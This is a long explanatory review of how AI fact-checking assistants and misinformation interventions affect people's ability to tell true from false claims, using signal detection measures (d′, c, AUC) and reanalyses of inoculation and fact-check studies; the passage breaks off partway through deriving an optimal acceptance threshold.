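# AI fact-checking assistants: improving discernment without spreading distrust

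## What does it mean to judge true and false claims well?

A fact-checking assistant is an AI system that flags claims for a user, verifies them or adds context to them. The term covers both general chatbots and tools built only for fact-checking. Smith School of Business' *Can this new way to fight misinformation work* describes purpose-built tools that match a claim against a database of claims fact-checkers have already examined, or that search for relevant evidence, filter it and show it beside the post the user is reading. Google's Fact Check Explorer does a basic version of the matching.

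Exchanges with a chatbot are more casual. Someone reads in a neighbourhood group that bananas are radioactive, pastes the sentence into the chat and asks whether it is true. The chatbot replies that it is, because bananas contain potassium and a tiny share of natural potassium is a radioactive isotope. It adds that the dose from eating one is harmless. The reply opens with a verdict, the assistant's stated judgement of the claim (true, false, mixed or unsure), then explains it. The user gains a correct belief. If the chatbot had dismissed the claim as scaremongering, the user would probably have rejected something true, and perhaps become a little more likely to dismiss the next odd-sounding claim.

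### Why false beliefs are only half the matter

Many studies of misinformation have measured success by how much people still believe false claims after a warning, a lesson or a correction. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023), in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, argue that this standard ignores whether people believe true claims. Rejecting a true claim often amounts to holding a false belief. For example, a person who disbelieves accurate reports that a vaccine works may in effect believe that it does not. True news is also far more common than false news on social media, so someone who doubts news in general will mostly be doubting accurate news. In addition, a test that contains only false claims cannot distinguish a discerning person from one who believes nothing.

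Adding true claims to a test and counting correct answers does not fully measure how well people judge claims. As *News Consumption and Misinformation Recognition* (2026) points out, two people can get the same score even if one believes everything and the other disbelieves everything. If half the claims are true and half are false, both would score 50%.

Believing false claims may not be a more common failing than doubting true ones. In the meta-analysis *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, Pfänder and Altay (2025) concluded that there is more room to raise acceptance of true news than to lower acceptance of false news. *Debunking Three Myths About Misinformation* also disputes that gullibility is the main source of inaccurate beliefs.

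A fair test therefore has to keep track of four outcomes.

| | The user accepts the claim | The user rejects the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **The claim is true** | Correct acceptance (a "hit") | Wrongful rejection (a "miss") |
| **The claim is false** | Wrongful acceptance (a "false alarm") | Correct rejection |

### Sensitivity and threshold

The names in quotation marks come from signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study how well people pick out a signal from noise. In *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, Batailler, Brannon and colleagues apply it to news by treating true items as the signal and false items as the noise.

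The model behind it is simple enough to picture. Every claim strikes the user as more or less convincing, so imagine all of them in a line from least to most convincing. True claims sit further up the line on average, but the two groups overlap, because some falsehoods sound plausible and some truths sound absurd. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in standard deviations. It is a measure of discernment, or how well a person tells true claims from false ones. The threshold, written c, is the point on the line above which the user accepts a claim. The formulas are:

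d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of true claims that the user accepts, and F is the share of false claims that the user accepts. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 70% becomes about 0.52 and 30% becomes about −0.52. A c of zero puts the threshold midway between the two groups, and a higher c means more doubt of all claims. Some researchers treat false claims as the signal instead, which does not change d′ but reverses the sign of c, so it is worth checking which convention each study uses before comparing them.

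Someone who accepts 99% of true claims and 1% of false ones has a d′ of 4.65, but d′ is infinite for a perfect score. Researchers avoid this by adjusting the counts slightly, for example by adding half a case to each of the four cells.

Suppose a user without help accepts 70 of 100 true claims and 30 of 100 false ones, and two assistants, A and B, each change how this user judges claims.

| | True claims accepted (of 100) | False claims accepted (of 100) | d′ | c | Accuracy |
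|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 70 | 30 | 1.05 | 0 | 70% |
| Assistant A | 55 | 18 | 1.04 | 0.39 | 68.5% |
| Assistant B | 75 | 18 | 1.59 | 0.12 | 78.5% |

Both assistants cut belief in false claims from 30 to 18, so a study that measured only belief in false claims would find no difference between them. With assistant A, however, the user believes 12 fewer false claims but also 15 fewer true ones. Here d′ is 0.126 − (−0.915), or about 1.04, which differs from the starting value only because the example uses whole numbers of claims. The user has become harder to convince but no better at telling true from false. An assistant that attached the same note of caution to every answer might produce this pattern. With assistant B, the user rejects more false claims and also accepts more true ones, so d′ rises by half and accuracy by 8.5 points.

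A higher threshold can be appropriate, depending on how common false claims are and how much harm each kind of error does. But Gawronski, Nahon and Ng stress in *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions* that threshold and sensitivity are distinct. People may accept falsehoods because they cannot tell them from truths or because they accept most claims, and the two problems need different remedies. They cite a study in which American Democrats and Republicans saw true and false political information. Participants' sensitivity was quite high when they judged whether items were true, but no better than chance when they decided whether to share them, even though their threshold for sharing was much higher.

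A single value of c can hide myside bias, the tendency to set a lower threshold for claims that suit one's existing views than for claims that do not. In *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026) treat this bias as a third factor alongside sensitivity and overall threshold. Researchers can measure it by calculating c separately for each kind of claim and taking the difference. An assistant could leave a user's average threshold unchanged while making that user more credulous about one political side and more dismissive of the other.

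### The trouble with the rating gap

Instead of reporting d′ or c, many studies ask participants to rate each headline on a scale, then subtract the average rating for false headlines from the average for true ones. Guay and colleagues recommend discernment as the main outcome, note that past work typically measures it with this gap, and advise researchers to also report the results for true and false items separately. This is clearly better than testing false claims alone. But *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment* (Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke, 2023) argues that the gap can change a good deal when discernment has not changed.

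The problem arises even with simple accept-or-reject answers. Suppose a credulous user accepts 90 of 100 true claims and 59 of 100 false ones, and that after a series of warnings the figures drop to 70 and 30. The user is no better at telling true claims from false ones, since d′ is 1.05 both before and after. Only the threshold for accepting a claim has changed, with c rising from about −0.75 to 0. Yet the gap between the two acceptance rates widens from 31 to 40 points, which looks like better discernment.

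Acceptance of false claims fell further because the threshold started low. Most true claims were well above it, while many false ones were just above it, so raising it mainly removed false claims. Raising it further begins to remove many true claims too. The user of assistant A, who accepts 55 true claims and 18 false ones, has an even higher threshold, and the gap shrinks again, to 37.

The credulous user does benefit in this example if true and false claims are equally common, because accuracy rises from 65.5% to 70%. A higher threshold may be what someone who believes too much needs. But the change isn't better discernment, and a researcher who calls it that may recommend more of the same treatment to people whose threshold is already high enough, which would make them less accurate.

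Rating scales add a further distortion because people use the numbers differently. Higham, the first author, gives the example of his own marking. In Canada, he was used to giving student essays an average mark of about 70%. After moving to Britain, where 70% is a first-class mark, he re-marked his first batch to bring the average down to about 62%. He thought no less of the essays but now required higher quality for a given mark.

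To show the size of the effect, Higham and colleagues modelled people who rate headlines from 1 to 7, keeping true and false headlines exactly one standard deviation apart in how true they seem. If these people spread their ratings over the whole scale, the gap between their average ratings for true and false headlines is 0.997 points. If they become stricter, the gap is 1.184. If they keep a neutral threshold but give mostly 1s and 7s, it is 2.180, more than double the first figure, although their ability to tell true from false hasn't changed.

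### AUC, and what d′ takes for granted

As a remedy, Higham and colleagues propose the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. To draw the curve, researchers treat each point on the rating scale as a possible threshold for acceptance and count the shares of true and false headlines that people accept at each one. In the first of the three patterns above, if only a rating of 7 counts as acceptance, people accept 2.3% of true headlines and 0.1% of false ones. If 6 counts too, the shares are 15.9% and 2.3%, and if 5 also counts, they are 50% and 15.9%. This continues until every rating counts and both shares reach 100%.

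Plot each pair as a point, with the share of false headlines on the horizontal axis and the share of true ones on the vertical, and join the points. For someone who cannot tell true from false, the result is a straight diagonal. The better the discernment, the further the curve bows towards the top left corner. A change of threshold mostly slides the points along the curve without altering its bow. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, calculate the area beneath it by adding up the trapezoids between neighbouring points:

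AUC = ½ Σ (Hₖ₊₁ + Hₖ)(Fₖ₊₁ − Fₖ)

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. It runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discernment and depends only on the order of the ratings. Across the three modelled patterns, AUC varied by just 0.019, while the gap varied by 1.183.

The choice of measure can change a study's conclusion. *Bad News* is a browser game meant to inoculate players against misinformation by teaching them manipulation techniques in advance, so that they recognize them later. In one experiment, players rated nine posts before and after the game. Their ratings fell for both true and fake posts, but further for the fake ones, and the original researchers interpreted the wider gap as better discernment. When Higham and colleagues reanalysed the data, AUC was 0.82 before the game and 0.83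 after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An index of doubt called B″D, which plays the same role as c, rose from 0.11 to 0.25.

One reanalysis does not settle whether inoculation works. In *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026) found that inoculation improved discrimination without adding doubt across 33 experiments. Nonetheless, researchers outside the group that criticised the gap have accepted the criticism. Altay and Pfänder, introducing their meta-analysis of misinformation interventions, agree that the simple difference in ratings conflates sensitivity with response bias, the general tendency towards belief or doubt that c measures.

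d′ is useful because it needs only two numbers and works with yes-or-no answers. But its formula holds only if the convincingness of claims follows a bell curve in both groups and the two curves are equally wide. When the widths differ, d′ changes with the user's threshold, even though it is meant to measure discernment independently of that threshold. Suppose the convincingness of true claims has a standard deviation 1.5 times that of false claims, and an average 1.5 standard deviations of the false group higher. A user with a low threshold might accept 84% of true claims and 50% of false ones, for a d′ of 1.0. If that user raises the threshold and accepts 50% and 7%, d′ comes out at about 1.5. It would indicate a large gain in discernment when only the threshold had changed.

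The curves for true and false claims could quite plausibly have different widths. Some true claims are common knowledge and others sound bizarre, while a researcher who invents the false ones may make them all about equally believable. AUC is the safer measure in such cases because calculating it with the trapezoid method requires no assumption about the shape of the curves.

The area under the curve does need graded ratings, though. Yes-or-no answers give the graph only one point between its two corners, and the trapezoids then add up to accuracy with true and false claims weighted equally. In the earlier example, that would be 0.70 for the unaided user and 0.685 with assistant A, even though sensitivity is the same. Even with graded ratings, straight lines between a few points run below a bowed curve and slightly understate the area. If the bell-curve assumptions hold, the two measures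 agree, so a d′ of 1.05 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.77, and assistant B's 1.59 to about 0.87.

These statistics don't show why people have grown more doubtful. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham describe two possibilities that produce identical numbers. People may find each claim as convincing as before but demand more before accepting it, or they may keep the same standard but find every claim, true or false, less convincing. The second could happen if people learn to spot emotional language and then notice it in sound journalism, where it is also common. These are different problems for someone designing an assistant. A user who demands too much might need reassurance about how often claims of a given kind turn out to be true, whereas a user who sees manipulation everywhere has learned an unreliable cue.

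### Doubting claims and distrusting institutions

Writers on misinformation use "generalized distrust" in two senses. In the first, a person accepts fewer claims, true and false alike, and c rises. In the second, a person loses trust in the press, scientists or government as a whole, which researchers usually measure by asking people how much they trust each of them. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, quotes Simchon and colleagues' assurance that inoculation can spread "without concerns about breeding generalized distrust". Their analysis concerns how people rate news items, so it supports the assurance only in the first sense. The same training could lower someone's opinion of journalists without changing their threshold for accepting claims.

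In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) studied 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants saw a fact-check, media literacy tips or news coverage of misinformation, except for a control group, which saw none of these. All participants then rated the accuracy of several true claims and several false ones, and separately reported their trust in journalists, social media, traditional media and scientists.

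The separation matters because the two kinds of distrust do not always change together. *Exposure to Higher Rates of False News Erodes Media Trust and Fuels Overconfidence* (Altay, Lyons and Modirrousta-Galian, 2024) reports two experiments that varied the proportion of false headlines shown to 2,735 American participants. A higher proportion lowered trust in the news but did not make participants rate the headlines themselves as less accurate. Measuring only claim ratings would have missed the loss of trust, while measuring only trust might have wrongly suggested that participants had begun to reject true headlines.

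Trust can fall in some institutions while rising in others. In the experiments in *How News Coverage of Misinformation Shapes Perceptions and Trust*, reading about misinformation made people trust news on social media less and print news more. *Misinformation in action*, which combined repeated surveys with records of people's online activity, linked exposure to fake news with lower trust in mainstream media across party lines, but with higher confidence in political institutions among moderates and conservatives. These links are correlations, so they do not prove that fake news caused either change. A single survey question about trust "in general" could miss such opposite changes because they could cancel out.

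## Do efforts against misinformation make people doubt true information?

Efforts against misinformation sometimes make people doubt true information. Most of the messages that Hoes and colleagues tested made people in the United States or Poland slightly less willing to believe true claims, though in the United States the effect disappeared within a week. Two reanalyses of inoculation studies found that inoculation mainly makes people more doubtful, while a third found that it improves discernment without adding doubt.

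### Three common messages and three redesigns

Hoes and colleagues ran their experiments between August and October 2022. In each country, they randomly assigned participants to a control group or to one of six groups that saw two posts at the top of a mock Facebook feed. Three of the six groups saw types of messages already in wide use, and the other three saw versions that the researchers had redesigned to try to avoid side effects.

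The standard fact-check drew attention to the politician or outlet behind a false claim, as the American fact-checker PolitiFact does by showing a speaker's picture and name. Hoes and colleagues suspected that blaming someone would lower trust, so their alternative focused on the claim itself. The standard media literacy message gave tips for spotting fake news, and its alternative gave tips for spotting partisan bias. The last two messages were news coverage of misinformation, one reporting on the problem without context and the other adding that misinformation is not widespread.

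Participants then rated three true claims and two false ones on a scale from 1 (not at all accurate) to 4 (very accurate). The researchers had invented the false claims, so nobody could have seen them before. The questions about trust covered seven institutions, including fact-checkers and the government.

The table gives the change in average rating compared with the control group, in points on the four-point scale. A dash means the researchers reported no statistically significant change.

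| Message | False claims, US | True claims, US | False claims, Poland | True claims, Poland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-check, focus on the speaker | −0.35 | −0.11 | −0.21 | – |
| Fact-check, focus on the claim (redesign) | −0.37 | – | −0.29 | −0.16 |
| Tips for spotting fake news | −0.14 | – | – | – |
| Tips for spotting bias (redesign) | – | −0.10 | – | −0.16 |
| News coverage without context | −0.14 | −0.13 | – | −0.13 |
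| News coverage with context (redesign) | −0.27 | −0.13 | – | −0.14 |

Fact-checks had the best results. In the United States, the standard version lowered belief in false claims by about 0.4 standard deviations and belief in true ones by about 0.16. In Poland, fact-checks were the only messages that clearly reduced belief in false claims, but four of the six messages reduced belief in true ones. The paper's abstract summarizes the results more favorably, stating that all the interventions reduced belief in false information.

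None of the messages had a significant effect in Hong Kong, although the estimated effects were mostly in the same direction. Hoes and colleagues suggest that age may partly explain this, because younger people may already have seen many corrections. Only 9.2% of the Hong Kong sample was 55 or older, compared with about a third in the other two countries.

In almost every comparison, the redesigned version did not differ significantly from the one it was meant to improve on. The claim-focused fact-check did not lower belief in true claims in the United States but did in Poland, where the speaker-focused version had no clear effect on that belief. Tips for spotting bias did worst, because they made people doubt true claims in both countries without clearly reducing belief in false ones.

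The changes may have been too subtle. More than a third of American participants failed a question that checked whether they had taken in the message, but the results were much the same among those who passed. A supplementary Bayesian analysis gave moderate evidence that the old and new versions differed, so it remains unclear whether a bolder redesign would work.

Trust in institutions barely changed, and most of the messages had no effect on it, either overall or for any particular institution. The side effect was therefore doubt about claims, the first of the two senses of generalized distrust. When the researchers surveyed the American participants again a week later, all the effects had disappeared, including the lower belief in false claims. This is reassuring about a single exposure to two posts, but the experiment did not test repeated exposure. Someone who consults a fact-checking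 assistant every day would be exposed again before the earlier effects had worn off.

At a reviewer's request, Hoes and colleagues also calculated the gap between ratings of true and false claims. In the United States, only the two fact-checks widened the gap. In Poland, news coverage without context narrowed it, and the other messages had no significant effect. These results are only a rough guide to discernment, because the gap can change when discernment does not. With only five claims per person, a better measure would be hard to calculate.

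### How a warning taints the truth

Of the six messages, the two about news coverage work much like general warnings. They tell readers that misinformation is a problem without saying which of the claims that follow are false. Only these two lowered belief in true claims in both countries regardless of version.

Psychologists call this spillover the tainted truth effect. The name comes from research on eyewitness memory, in which warning people that a later account of an event contained errors led them to reject accurate details from that account too. Clayton and colleagues found a similar effect with news in a 2020 experiment that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham describe. A general warning about misleading information on social media reduced people's belief in both true and false headlines, and Clayton's team concluded that such warnings "pose a potential hazard".

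A specific warning can also make people doubt true information if the warning is wrong. Freeze, Baumgartner and colleagues (2021), in *Fake Claims of Fake News*, compared valid warnings about misleading news with false warnings about accurate news. Valid warnings helped people discard errors only slightly, while false warnings made accurate news seem less credible and led people to discard authentic information.

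An assistant could cause either problem. A standing reminder that much of what circulates online is false is a general warning, and every true claim that the user reads afterwards is exposed to it. A verdict of "false" on a true claim is a mistaken label. Removing the reminder fixes the first problem, whereas only better fact-checking fixes the second. (Labels can also mislead in the opposite direction, if users take the absence of one as a sign that a claim has passed a check.)

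### The argument over inoculation

Inoculation goes further than a warning by trying to teach people what to look for. The psychologist William McGuire proposed in the 1960s that exposure to a weakened argument builds resistance to stronger ones, much as a vaccine does. Modern versions focus on the techniques used in misinformation instead of particular arguments.

Much of the evidence concerns two browser games. In *Bad News*, which takes about 15 minutes, the player is a fake-news producer trying to win followers without losing credibility. The player learns six techniques, including impersonation, emotional language and conspiracy theories. *Go Viral!* takes about five minutes, covers three techniques and deals only with COVID-19.

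Modirrousta-Galian and Higham searched for studies of such games that had collected ratings of both true and false items and whose raw data they could obtain. Five papers qualified out of 41 candidates. One of the five had gathered ratings of true items without reporting them at all, and another had left them out of its main analysis. The table gives AUC and B″D, the index of doubt, for the people who played the games:

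| Game and year of the original paper | AUC before | AUC after | B″D before | B″D after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bad News*, 2019 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.09 | 0.04 |
| *Bad News*, 2020 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| *Bad News*, 2020, another paper, item set A | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| *Bad News*, 2020, same paper, item set B | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| *Bad News*, 2021, experiment 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 | −0.16 | 0.14 |
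| *Bad News*, 2021, experiment 2 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| *Go Viral!*, 2021, study 1 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| *Go Viral!*, 2021, study 2 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.21 |

B″D rose in every row, and the increase was statistically significant in all but one. AUC never rose by more than 0.03, and the increase was significant in only three rows. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham concluded that, when the true and false items were comparable, the games did not help players tell them apart and simply made players call more items false.

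The condition about comparable items matters because the largest dataset, with 13,564 players, did show a small improvement. In that 2019 study of *Bad News*, the researchers wrote all three false items themselves, each around a technique that the game teaches, and took the two true items from world events. Players could have learned to recognize the style of the invented items without becoming better at judging real news. The study also had no control group, which matters because in the second *Go Viral!* study, AUC rose from 0.86 to 0.89 among players but also from 0.84 to 0.86 among people who had not played.

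Simchon and colleagues, who include leading proponents of inoculation, reached the opposite conclusion from 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. The experiments covered videos as well as games, and discrimination improved consistently across both formats. The team used a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates each experiment's effect and the overall effect together.

A third analysis sides mostly with the critics. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, a preprint, pools individual data from 30 experiments with 30,530 participants. It is a network meta-analysis, a method that compares several interventions at once, even when few experiments have tested them against one another. The main results, from the preprint's supplement, show each intervention's effect relative to no intervention, with 95% intervals in brackets:

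| Intervention | Participants | Change in d′ | Change in c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoculation | 729 | 0.00 (−0.13 to 0.14) | 0.10 (0.01 to 0.21) |
| Media literacy | 5,015 | 0.08 (0.00 to 0.16) | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.16) |
| Writing letters to elders | 1,458 | 0.05 (−0.09 to 0.20) | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) |
| Accuracy prompts | 1,150 | 0.04 (−0.10 to 0.20) | 0.00 (−0.09 to 0.09) |
| Bias awareness | 377 | 0.02 (−0.18 to 0.21) | 0.04 (−0.25 to 0.32) |
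| Feedback | 57 | 0.15 (−0.21 to 0.51) | 0.21 (−0.09 to 0.53) |
| Financial incentives | 1,246 | 0.20 (0.09 to 0.31) | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.05) |

These changes are small. The unaided user from the previous section accepts 70 of 100 true claims and 30 of 100 false ones. By these estimates, the same person would accept about 66 true and 26 false claims after inoculation, and about 74 true and 27 false claims with a financial incentive to answer correctly. The financial incentive is the only intervention in the table that clearly improved discernment, and it did not make people more doubtful.

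The commonly cited experiments by Hoes and colleagues don't show that inoculation shifts bias without improving discrimination, although Stafford presents them as an independent demonstration that it does. None of their six messages was an inoculation, and their main analysis compared average ratings instead of using signal detection theory. The message closest to an inoculation, tips for spotting fake news, had no significant effect on belief in true claims in either the United States or Poland.

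### Why the reanalyses disagree

Part of the disagreement is probably about statistical power, the chance that a study will detect an effect that exists. Some groups in the games reanalysis were small, with as few as 54 players. AUC did not fall in any of the eight rows, and the simple average of the changes is an increase of 0.02. In the five control groups, the average change was close to zero. A small experiment could easily miss a gain of that size, while a pooled analysis of 37,000 people could detect it. A series of non-significant results can therefore be compatible with a significant pooled result. The gain still may not be real, because the same problem with the test items could have produced it in several experiments.

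The network meta-analysis had less power on this question than you would expect from its overall sample size, because only 729 of the 19,260 participants in its main analysis received inoculation. The upper end of its interval for the change in sensitivity is 0.14. For someone who starts with a d′ of 1.05, a gain that large would raise AUC from about 0.77 to 0.80. So the preprint's estimate of zero does not rule out an improvement as large as any in the games reanalysis.

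#### When a higher threshold harms belief in true claims

The three analyses also disagree less than they seem to, because a rise in c, or in B″D, need not mean that people believe fewer true claims. Suppose a game cuts a user's acceptance of false claims from 30% to 22% while acceptance of true ones stays at 70%, as its designers would want. Then d′ rises from 1.05 to 1.30, but c also rises, from 0 to 0.12, because the user accepts fewer claims overall.

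Rearranging the formulas for d′ and c shows when true claims suffer:

z(H) = d′/2 − c

The acceptance rate for true claims (H) falls only if c, the bias toward answering "false", rises by more than half the increase in d′, the ability to tell true claims from false ones. In the 2019 study of *Bad News*, acceptance of true items stayed about the same and acceptance of false ones fell, so the extra "false" responses were mostly correct. More worryingly, in the network meta-analysis, inoculation raised c by 0.10 without increasing d′, which implies that people accepted fewer true claims.

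Simchon and colleagues report that inoculation improved discrimination without changing bias. If their measure of bias behaves like c, then by the same formula, inoculated people accepted more of the reliable news and less of the unreliable news.

#### Which news items people judged

Whether an inoculation improves discernment depends heavily on the test items. If every false item uses a technique from the lesson and no true item does, people can score well by looking for the technique. In everyday news, some true stories use these techniques and some false ones don't.

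Spiridonova, Stavrova and van Beest (2025), in *Does protection come at a cost?*, addressed this by drawing headlines at random from a collection of real-world news, both true and false. Inoculation made people rate false headlines as less accurate but did not change their ratings of true ones, and it did not make them more cynical. In two further studies, the researchers found that false headlines contained more misinformation techniques than true ones, and that inoculation worked better on headlines with more of these techniques. They concluded that side effects are unlikely, but that inoculation may be less effective than researchers had assumed.

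This is some of the more persuasive evidence for inoculation because nobody chose the headlines to suit the lesson. It also gives a reason to expect smaller gains outside the laboratory, since a false headline written in a sober style would have few of the signs that inoculation teaches readers to notice.

#### Who ran the experiments

Stafford points out that Simchon and colleagues used only their own research group's studies. He praises their preregistration and open data, and says the analysis moved him towards thinking that inoculation works. But he cautions that pooling studies cannot remove a flaw they all share. For example, if the group tended to use false items with obvious but unrealistic signs of falsehood, all 33 experiments would have the same problem. He says he doesn't know whether such a flaw exists.

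The critics' reanalysis has the same problem, since it also relied on experiments by proponents of the games. New data from other researchers would be more informative than another analysis of the same experiments. The random-headline studies provide some, as does *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*. In that study, an inoculation that emphasized accuracy made people slightly better at recognizing false statements that argued for delaying climate action. It made no meaningful difference to their judgements of true statements, whether these supported climate action or delay.

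Earlier studies often did not collect the data needed to tell whether efforts against misinformation make people doubt true information. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 42 studies, found that 31 reported how credible people thought misinformation was, but only 12 reported how well people distinguished it from real information. In 35 of the 42, researchers took their measurements immediately afterward, so there is much less evidence about whether any benefit or side effect lasts.

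#### How the analysts handled the ratings

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham kept the full rating scale, which AUC requires. The network meta-analysis reduced ratings to "true" or "false" to calculate d′ and c. This is awkward for a seven-point scale like the one in the *Bad News* studies, because a rating of 4 is neither. According to the supplement, the analysts treated midpoint ratings as missing and then excluded participants with missing values, which removed 27.68% of participants overall.

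Read literally, that rule would completely exclude anyone who chose 4 for even one headline. The remaining participants would be people who always took a side, and they may respond to inoculation differently from people who are often unsure. The supplement's sensitivity analysis, which checks whether the results hold under stricter conditions, could not resolve this because all the experiments left in it used scales without a midpoint and none tested inoculation.

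The preprint's abstract reports that improvements in discrimination became evident after three to four weeks, but in the detailed results the improvement is associated with the passage of time and seems to include people in the control groups. At four weeks, the estimate for inoculated participants was 0.22 lower than that general improvement would predict, enough to cancel it. Participants may have improved through practice with the test, or the experiments with long follow-ups may have differed in other ways.

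#### A fourth analysis

A larger independent meta-analysis could help. In December 2024, Pfänder and Altay registered a plan for one, titled *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?* They will calculate changes in d′ and c for each experiment, combine them, and check whether the effects vary with the type of intervention, the participant's age and whether the news matches the participant's politics. They too will reduce ratings to two categories, but they plan to drop only the midpoint answers, which should keep more participants in the analysis.

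Six months later, in a talk titled *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, Pfänder and Altay (2025) presented the data they had gathered by then from 13 experiments with about 18,700 participants. The experiments tested media literacy, warning labels and similar measures. Pfänder and Altay concluded that it was not yet clear whether such interventions help people tell true information from false or just make them more sceptical. None of the experiments tested an inoculation game, so the analysis at that stage could not have settled the dispute.

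### Why doubt spreads to true claims

The simplest explanation is that talk of misinformation makes people wary. Hoes and colleagues suggest that words such as "misinformation" and "fake news" may prime people to distrust everything they read, and they point to the combative tone of slogans like "Fight the Fake". People would then be harder to convince of any claim, including true ones.

The results of the network meta-analysis fit this explanation fairly well. Media literacy, inoculation and letters to elders all direct attention to falsehood, and all three raised the threshold. Accuracy prompts, which only ask people to consider whether something is accurate, did not change it. Neither did payment for correct answers, which gives people a reason to avoid both kinds of mistake, since they also lose money by calling true items false. But these comparisons are across experiments with different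 participants, so something other than the emphasis on falsehood may explain the pattern.

The bias tips lowered belief in true claims. Hoes and colleagues had expected that teaching people to look for slant instead of falsehood would avoid general suspicion, partly because the tips also covered how to recognize balanced reporting. Perhaps any lesson in what is wrong with the news makes people warier of it. Or, as the researchers suggest, many people may not distinguish between biased news and false news.

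Another possibility is that people learn cues that true and false claims share, such as emotional language. Spiridonova and colleagues found that false headlines contain more manipulation techniques than true ones, so such cues are somewhat informative. But some true headlines use them too, and these are the most likely to be wrongly doubted. Average ratings of true news could hide this effect, since most true headlines might be unaffected.

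If this explanation is right, narrow lessons should be better than broad ones. The climate inoculation affected judgements of one kind of false statement but not of others. An assistant could similarly explain what is wrong with a particular claim, such as one based on a graph that starts in an unrepresentative year, instead of telling the user that graphs are often misleading.

The remaining explanation is that efforts against misinformation make it seem more common than it is. Someone who thinks half of all news is false has good reason to be more skeptical than someone who thinks very little is. Media attention could encourage this impression. Hoes and colleagues counted 1,979 articles in major American newspapers that used terms such as "fake news" or "misinformation" in 2010, and 9,012 in 2017.

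Experiments so far give only weak support to the idea that people doubt true information because they overestimate how common misinformation is. If this were the main cause, telling people that misinformation is not widespread should have helped, but news coverage with that context reduced belief in true claims about as much as coverage without it. Experiments by Altay and colleagues also count against the idea, because a higher proportion of false headlines did not lower accuracy ratings. However, the test of context was mild because the message gave no figures, and Hoes and colleagues think a number might have done more to correct people's impressions.

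## How much doubt is the right amount?

The right amount of doubt depends on what share of the claims a person sees are false, and on how harmful it is to believe a false claim or reject a true one. When false claims are rare and both mistakes are equally harmful, someone judging by a general impression should accept almost everything. People in experiments are much more skeptical than that, but experiments usually show them a far higher share of false claims than studies have found in ordinary news.

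### Where people stand

The broadest evidence comes from Pfänder and Altay's meta-analysis of 67 articles, in which 194,438 participants from 40 countries rated the accuracy of true news and of false news, most of it from fact-checking websites. On average, participants rated the true news 1.12 standard deviations (Cohen's d) more accurate than the false news, and 298 of the 303 estimates showed a difference in the same direction. Most people can therefore tell the two apart fairly well when asked to.

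Participants also leaned towards doubting true news, with a d of 0.32. This figure compares the error in rating true headlines with the error in rating false ones. Suppose true headlines get an average rating of 0.60 and false ones 0.36, on a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true). True headlines are then rated 0.40 too low and false ones 0.36 too high, so the error is slightly larger for true news. The 0.32 is therefore not a value of c, the threshold measure, although Pfänder and Altay report that their findings held when they applied d′ and c to the studies with raw data.

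The lean is an average, and individuals varied a good deal. Among 42,074 participants with individual data, 59% erred more by doubting true news and 35% erred more by believing false news. Participants leaned toward doubting news that favored the other political side (d = 0.58) but showed no clear lean on news that favored their own. They were about equally good at telling true from false in both cases. According to a summary by the John Templeton Foundation, Gawronski, Nahon and Ng similarly conclude that partisan bias more often makes people doubt unwelcome truths than believe welcome falsehoods.

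There are reasons to be cautious about the 0.32. A survey that asks whether a headline is accurate makes people think about accuracy, so they may be less discerning, and perhaps less doubtful, when scrolling through a feed. The choice of headlines matters even more. Three American studies, with 10,170 participants, collected headlines automatically soon after publication instead of picking falsehoods that fact-checkers had already exposed. Their participants were less discerning and leaned towards belief. The rating scale also made a difference, as the lean towards doubt was 0.51 in studies with a four-point scale and close to zero in those with a seven-point scale.

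A second meta-analysis, *Susceptibility to online misinformation* by Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024), pooled 256,337 true-or-false judgements by 11,561 Americans and found no overall bias toward believing or doubting headlines. Participants were right about 68.5% of true headlines and 67.2% of false ones, close to the 70% of each that the unaided user gets right in the earlier example. Some individual studies found a bias toward belief and others toward doubt. Overall, the average participant's threshold seems near neutral, perhaps slightly on the side of doubt.

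A neutral threshold suits the experiments because almost all the studies that Sultan and colleagues pooled used equal numbers of true and false headlines. Most people see a different mix in their news.

### Deriving the best threshold

Accepting a claim does harm only if the claim is false, and rejecting it does harm only if the claim is true. A person should therefore accept a claim when the expected harm of rejecting it is greater:

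P(true, given the impression) × cost of wrongful rejection > P(false, given the impression) × cost of wrongful acceptance

The impression is how convincing the claim seems. Bayes' rule splits the odds that the claim is true into two parts, the odds before the person considers how convincing it is and the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often true claims make exactly this impression than false claims do. Rearranging the inequality gives the rule that the person should accept the claim when its likelihood ratio exceeds β, where

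β = [P(false) / P(true)] × [cost of wrongful acceptance / cost of wrongful rejection]

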